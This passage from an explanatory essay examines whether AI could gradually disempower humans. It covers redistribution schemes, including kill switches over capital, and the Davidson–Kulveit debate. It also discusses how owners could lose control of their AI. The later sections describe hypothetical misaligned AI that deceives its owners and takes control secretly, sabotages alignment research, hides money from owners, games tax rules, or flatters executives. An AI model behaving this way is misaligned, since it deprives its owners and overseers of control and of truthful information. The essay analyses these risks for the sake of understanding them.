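| **Tax policy** | Favours AI owners who can withhold revenue, or the government if it can take their profits | Favours what AI systems want, such as cheap electricity, even if owners would prefer higher dividends | Moves toward whatever helps a state keep up with its rivals, even if its leaders and AI owners would prefer something else |
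| **Can owners reverse an AI decision?** | Yes, and the AI systems carry out the new order | Only if the AI systems cooperate, perhaps in return for something | Yes, but the company loses ground and may have to change back |
| **Who directs spending?** | Owners and government leaders | AI systems, within limits they agree with humans | Nobody overall, and money goes to whatever helps companies and states grow |

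Low taxes on AI companies would fit all three, so they would be poor evidence for any one of them. A better test would be a case where the owners of a highly automated company ordered it to give up some growth and pay them larger dividends. If the company paid and stayed in business, restatement would look right. If its AI systems found ways to avoid paying, that would support extension. If the company paid and then lost its market to rivals that had reinvested everything, that would support departure.

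More than one interpretation could be right. Owners might stay in control in industries with little competition, while competition elsewhere forces owners to leave most decisions to AI. An early stage that looks like power concentration could also later become a loss of power for humans in general, as Drago and Laine suggest.

### What redistribution could fix

If the problem is that AI owners gain what citizens lose, the obvious remedy is to make more people owners or give them a share of the income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several ways to do this by how much control people would get over the capital that produced the income. It sets aside how the government would raise the money, the part bargaining theorists would worry about most.

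| Proposal | What people get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal basic income** | Regular cash payments | The government stops paying |
| **Sovereign wealth fund** | Dividends from shares that the government owns for them | Officials use the shares for their own purposes |
| **Universal basic capital** | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them | Small shareholders fail to act together |
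| **Basic capital with "kill switches"** | Equipment that they can direct, shut down or destroy | Someone shuts down something essential |

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can leave people more dependent on the state. Suppose a household earns $30,000 in wages and pays $6,000 in tax. A government that angers the household puts that $6,000 at risk. If the household loses its wages and lives on $30,000 from the government instead, its income is no lower, but the government has no tax from it to lose and can threaten to cut the payments.

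Trammell and Ho think the prospects for a basic income may be less bleak than this suggests. Rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, including the elderly and disabled. They argue that such payments could continue indefinitely because each rich taxpayer helps to fund a legal system that makes the others pay. But a crisis, or a new agreement among the rich, could upset that arrangement. Shares would protect people better, because shareholders could collect dividends directly from a company even if it moved abroad.

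In the earlier example, after automation, workers could put 2 of the government's revenue at risk and owners could put 32 at risk. If workers received half the owners' shares and the power to move the profits from them, the figures would become 18 and 16, giving workers slightly more leverage than the remaining owners. This would require millions of small shareholders to have real voting rights and act together. A sovereign wealth fund could act for all of them, but government officials would then control the shares.

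The AI tax that *Position* recommends would give governments money to support people, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors, which would help keep people needed. Drago and Laine likewise want AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, though companies would have to find those tools worth using.

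Wider ownership would help less if AI systems themselves had gained leverage. Citizens would own the companies but might still have to bargain with the AI managers. They would need the power to replace the managers or shut them down, which a kill switch would give them directly. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far control over capital could go, and they acknowledge that the switches could be extremely dangerous if governments introduced them badly.

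If competition is the problem, redistributing shares does little to solve it. Human review slows a company's growth whether it has one owner or a million. The new shareholders could vote for review and let their company fall behind, or skip it and collect larger dividends. Using a kill switch would also set their company back unless the owners of competing companies used theirs too.

Redistribution might not survive this kind of competition. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. A remedy would then have to slow all the competitors at once. If one country required human review in every company, its own companies could no longer gain an advantage by skipping it, but foreign companies still could. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination as well as limits on what AI systems may own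 and decide. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule slows growth, the more companies and countries stand to gain by evading it.

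## Whether owners can lose control of the AI they own

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that AI could shift political voice away from all humans depends on owners and senior officials losing control of their own AI systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that they would lose control unless the systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals their owners didn't want.

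### The case that owners stay in charge

If AI replaced human workers, people would earn no wages, but some would still own the AI companies, data centres and land, and they would receive the income that used to go to workers. Davidson points out that an owner wouldn't need any special skill to keep up with her rivals, because she could let AI systems invest her money without ever checking on them. Competition might force her to leave the decisions to AI, but not to give it the profits.

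Davidson argues similarly that state officials with formal power over AI systems would keep that power as long as the systems followed instructions. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to prevent it.

Davidson guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this rough estimate after spending a couple of days on the paper. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that gradual disempowerment doesn't have to be as likely as those two dangers to deserve attention. Davidson agreed and qualified his claim.

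They also disagree about what "alignment" means. Jan Kulveit wrote in the comments on Davidson's post that the danger remains even if AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that the danger would disappear if alignment meant acting on what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger.

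Kulveit also doubted that property would protect people as well as Davidson expects, because owners rely on the state to enforce their rights. Davidson replied that owners already rely on the state today. Another participant pointed out that someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas someone who lived entirely on investments would have nothing to fall back on. This is a good reason for owners to fear officials. But if officials took the property, they would gain what the owners lost, so power would still be concentrated.

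### Power that exists only on paper

Kulveit's main example of formal power without real power is the British Crown. The king's officials have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century, and the modern tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could heavily influence these taxes and spend the money, but Charles III can do neither. An AI owner might likewise receive income in her own name but have little say in how AI systems earned or used it.

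A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power in a gradual, unnoticed way. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II fled when his opponents invited in a replacement. After the French executed Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to the usual fear of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

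British kings lost power largely through violence in the seventeenth century, but they also lost it peacefully because they needed Parliament's money and support. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment. The last British monarch to dismiss a government was William IV, who removed one he disliked in 1834. His new ministers couldn't win a majority in the House of Commons, and within five months he had to take the old ones back.

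The Crown's decline fits bargaining theories well because Parliament could withhold something that kings needed. AI owners would lose power in the same way only if someone could withhold something they needed. AI systems that could refuse to work might be in Parliament's position, but obedient systems would not.

Kulveit gives another reason why people at the top could lose control. He expects a government's or company's AI to serve the institution itself, and he thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. If the US government's AI systems put the government's established interests first, a president might do little more than approve their decisions. If they obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist.

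David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines how this might happen. A government deploys an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first, while others want them to favour national interests. The system ends up with a muddled mixture, which rival factions keep trying to edit. Eventually it focuses on growing one power structure, and everyone outside that structure permanently loses influence.

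Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice such a problem and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI system that was loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. His first question is harder to answer for a dictatorship than for a democracy, where a president alone can't change the principles of a court's AI system. But the president, Congress and the courts could change the systems together. One official's lack of control doesn't mean humans as a group have lost it, and in Duvenaud's story the people who run the favoured power structure may still be in charge.

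### The landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that people could lose economic power without anyone seizing their property. He compared them to the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital in their societies and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from it. Yet within one or two centuries, they were minor figures at best. Duvenaud made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, adding that English landowners had the right political connections and could see what was happening.

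Millidge gives several reasons for the landowners' decline. Factories, railways and mines grew much faster than farm rents. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify or invest in. Successful factory owners could also use their profits to build more factories, so they needed little more outside money.

Landowners also knew less about industry than about farming. They could charge a tenant farmer almost everything above a bare living because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so they couldn't set the rent high enough to capture most of the gain. Millidge expects independent AI systems to keep some of the value they create because human investors, similarly, would often be unable to tell how much the systems' work was worth.

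Even a small loss of this kind adds up. If newcomers take a fraction *l* of what the original owners hold in each round of growth, the original owners' share of the economy after *n* rounds is:

share = (1 − l)ⁿ

If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1 per cent each round, they hold half of it after about 69 rounds, or after about 14 rounds if it shrinks by 5 per cent. Millidge concludes that they could keep control of a changing economy only if they captured all of the new value.

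The formula may overstate how fast the original owners' share declines, because it assumes newcomers take a portion of everything the original owners have, whereas Millidge's explanation is mainly about newcomers capturing new wealth. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and newcomers capture 1 per cent of the growth that the original owners would otherwise have received. The original owners' wealth then grows by 9.9 per cent a year, and their share of the economy falls very slowly.

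| Share that newcomers capture | Time until original owners hold half, if they lose a share of all their wealth | Time until original owners hold half, if they lose only a share of new wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 69 rounds | About 760 years |
| **5 per cent** | 14 rounds | About 150 years |
| **50 per cent** | 1 round | About 15 years |

Faster growth shortens these times, as Millidge says. But even if the economy doubled every year, newcomers who captured 1 per cent of the growth would need about 138 years to own half the economy. Millidge is right that any steady loss would matter eventually, but whether it would matter to people alive today depends on its size.

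He thinks the original owners captured less than half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution and capture less than half today, which would point to the last row of the table. He gives no figures for this. He also attributes much of the industrialists' success to their scarcity, because there were many landowners and very few people who knew how to run a factory. Capable AI systems might not be scarce for long, since their developers can copy them.

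British landowners also kept their position longer than the comparison suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that they made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century into the Industrial Revolution. Some profited from industrialization. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and other aristocrats owned land that cities needed. From the late 1870s, cheap American grain cut farm rents, and Parliament later raised taxes on inherited estates. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block tax bills. Competition from industry was therefore only one cause of the aristocrats' decline.

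The people who overtook the aristocracy were also human. Prussian factory owners took landowners' places in the upper voting classes, and British industrialists grew rich on profits that the law let them keep. AI systems have no such right, so if one makes an unexpected billion dollars, the money belongs to the company that owns it. The history of the aristocracy is good evidence that today's rich could lose out to a new group of AI owners, but much weaker evidence that humans in general could lose out to AI, unless AI systems can keep some of what they earn.

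### Whether AI systems could save

Davidson doubts that AI systems could accumulate much wealth of their own. If they earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, people could quickly build more computers and run more systems, and competition would push wages down to the cost of running a system, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people.

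A commenter replied that the argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson admitted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come close.

Even a small margin could add up to a lot of money. Suppose an AI system earns $10 an hour and pays $9.90 for computing power. A million copies running all year, each saving ten cents an hour, would together save about $876 million. The human owners of the computers would receive about $87 billion, so they would still have far more money than the AI systems, at least until the systems bought enough computers of their own.

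The commenter also thought AI systems would be as hard to tax as corporations, because they could set up networks of companies and disguise their own consumption as a business expense. Davidson found this an interesting way for AI systems to steer the economy toward what they wanted, and noted that they could do this even if they earned no wages.

At present, AI systems can save money only in someone else's name. Even the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners. Davidson thinks humans should ultimately own any company that AI runs, unless there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Humans would keep legal title under such a rule, but an AI system might still hide money or control an account that its owner never checked.

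If humans kept all the property, they might divide it in very different ways. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an argument that today's distribution of wealth would freeze. AI would do the work of entrepreneurs, so nobody could rise by founding a company. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

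One participant in the discussion of Davidson's post doubted that good advice would be enough, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another replied that the rules on who may invest restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Unequal access would therefore mainly help humans who could already invest in the best companies.

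In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel reach almost the opposite conclusion to Millidge's. They expect that, without strong redistribution, patient human investors would end up owning nearly everything once machines could do all the work. In a hypothetical example, two groups each start with half the world's wealth and earn 20 per cent a year. One spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year and the other 10 per cent. After 50 years, the group that spends less owns about 97 per cent of the wealth.

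But the same arithmetic would help any AI system that could own property, because it might have no use for luxuries. If such systems started with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested their entire annual return of 20 per cent, they would take about 270 years to overtake humans who earned the same return but spent 2 per cent of their wealth each year. Trammell and Patel's forecast therefore depends on the law continuing to reserve property for humans, or on some humans reinvesting at least as much of their returns as the AI systems do.

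Duvenaud fears that independent AI systems would eventually buy people out. He compares humanity to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely try to help them. Other people in the city care only about their own growth and bid more and more for the land. Even monkeys who own shares in the economy eventually have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story depends on many assumptions. One is that the city people can own what they earn, which AI systems currently can't.

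### Ownership without control

People could own everything and still have little control over it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In many of them, shares were spread among so many people that no shareholder had enough votes to direct the managers. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T, for example, owned less than 1 per cent of it. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 companies and 58 per cent of their combined wealth. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that they had often presumed this control without direct evidence.

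Millidge thinks AI would make the problem worse. An investor with money in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers work on nothing else. AI managers would know even more than human ones and act much faster. People could lose any practical ability to decide what the companies did long before they lost their shares.

In 1932, Berle and Means described companies in which no shareholder was big enough to matter. Shareholders have since found ways to regain some control, including hostile takeovers and executive pay linked to share prices. The problem also doesn't apply to some of the most important AI owners, who hold large blocks of votes. Google's founders have a majority of the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta. They would still need to understand what their AI systems were doing.

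AI could also strengthen the people with legal control by replacing employees who can defy them. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the employees could refuse to work. If obedient AI systems had been doing their work, the board might have kept Altman out.

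Owners who replaced their managers and staff with AI would therefore lose control only if the AI was harder to direct than the people had been.

### Misaligned AI

Owners could lose control of AI they still own because the AI is misaligned, because using their authority puts them at a competitive disadvantage, or because they willingly give up control. These causes can occur together, but they have different remedies, and bargaining theories describe some of them better than others.

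Misalignment is already a practical problem, since in 2026 one developer's own agents acted against its instructions. But an isolated failure differs from a lasting loss of control, because the developer can still shut the agents down, change them or stop using them.

Severely misaligned systems might seek power for themselves, but researchers usually treat that as a separate danger. The distinctive version of gradual disempowerment involves milder failures, in which an AI system performs well on whatever people can check and neglects their interests elsewhere, but never tries to take over. Davidson finds this plausible but doubts that it would last, because developers could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research. If the systems were aligned well enough to help, each generation could improve the next. If they secretly sabotaged the research, they would already be seeking power.

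He allows for an exception in which the systems care only about getting a good score and have no interest in improving alignment, but do nothing to stop people from working on it. People would then probably notice the problem but might not manage to fix it.

Bargaining theories can describe a misaligned AI system, like the managers of A-corps, when it openly withholds cooperation to get something it wants. There is no bargain if the system deceives its owner and takes control in secret, because she never gets an offer to accept or refuse. There is also no bargain if the system does careless work that she can't check, because it isn't asking for anything in return.

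### Competition between owners

An owner with perfectly obedient AI might still give up control to keep up with her rivals. The co-author who challenged Davidson's comparison of risks thought some people would accept a deal like "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which they would no longer control their AI. Anyone who refused might fall behind within that century.

Such a deal could tempt even a fairly patient person. For someone who values each year's income at 97 per cent of the previous year's, income after the first hundred years makes up only about 5 per cent of the total value. She would give up all the later income for an income about 5 per cent higher during those hundred years.

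Davidson replied that this story still involves misalignment, because an owner with aligned AI could hand over control to a system that would keep representing her interests. The co-author denied this and said that people face real trade-offs between short-term and long-term goals. But he also expected technical limitations to make aligned AI perform much worse than other AI. Developers might then know how to build aligned systems, but competition could keep owners from using them.

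Owners could avoid this by agreeing not to use such systems. Davidson thinks they would probably succeed, because only a few companies and countries lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two rival owners each gain 3 a year if both use only aligned AI, and 1 a year if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 a year and the other gets nothing. Each owner values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's and will permanently abandon the agreement after catching the other cheating. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it stays secret for at least seven years.

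The agreement is much weaker if a short lead can become permanent. If one year of cheating let an owner keep gaining 5 a year forever, the other owner's threat to retaliate would be ineffective and cheating would be worthwhile immediately. Whether owners could protect themselves therefore depends heavily on how quickly they could detect cheating and whether the victim could catch up.

Davidson himself suggested why detection might be hard. To check that another country's AI would keep a promise, an AI system might need to inspect the other AI's code and all its training data. The other country might refuse, for fear that the inspector would pass on secrets. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries, in which hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree. To compete, an owner would have to use AI systems that gave her less than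 1 per cent of the value they produced and kept the rest for their own purposes. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because he expects power to be in fewer hands.

Duvenaud isn't sure that clever advisers would help. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to commit their own sides to threats that couldn't be withdrawn. A state with a weaker diplomat might also reject a complicated agreement for fear of a trick. He thinks the answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent at the same time.

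Bargaining theories can explain much of the negotiation between owners. For example, the leading owner may demand a larger share than the others will accept, and there may be no obviously fair way to divide the benefits. But if the talks fail and every owner loses control, no bargain has taken place.

### Owners who give control away

Some owners might hand decisions to AI without pressure from rivals. Davidson thinks this could be good if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An owner who follows better advice may get more of what she wants. She keeps control of the decisions she delegates as long as she can understand the important choices and change her mind.

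An owner would lose control of her AI if she made the handover permanent. Davidson suggests that competition could encourage a culture in which people believe AI deserves to inherit the future. They might prefer AI systems that flattered them and dismiss warnings from more truthful ones as political attacks. Companies would have a commercial reason to sell flattering AI, and their executives might come to believe what it told them. Davidson has doubts about this too, because employees would have good reasons to want truthful AI for themselves, and a company could use it internally even if customers disliked it.

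Wealth might not protect owners from such a change. Kulveit argued that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence people who are far richer. He thinks, for example, that anonymous social media accounts have influenced Elon Musk's opinions, even though the people behind them may have almost no money. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. He also thought that people who adopted harmful ideas would visibly do worse, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

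A commenter suggested that AI writers might persuade owners to give up power, and found a precedent in eighteenth-century France. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although he attacked much of what it stood for, because few other writers were as entertaining. Some rulers and nobles sincerely came to agree with such writers and gave up powers before anyone forced them to. But the commenter doubted that AI writers would have Voltaire's advantage, because good writing would no longer be scarce. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1 per cent of the AI writers, those writers might be about as entertaining as the other 99 per cent.

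Bargaining theories explain little about whether owners can lose control of their AI, because they take what people want as given and predict what people will trade to get it. An owner who sincerely comes to believe that AI should rule gives up her political voice without needing anything in return.
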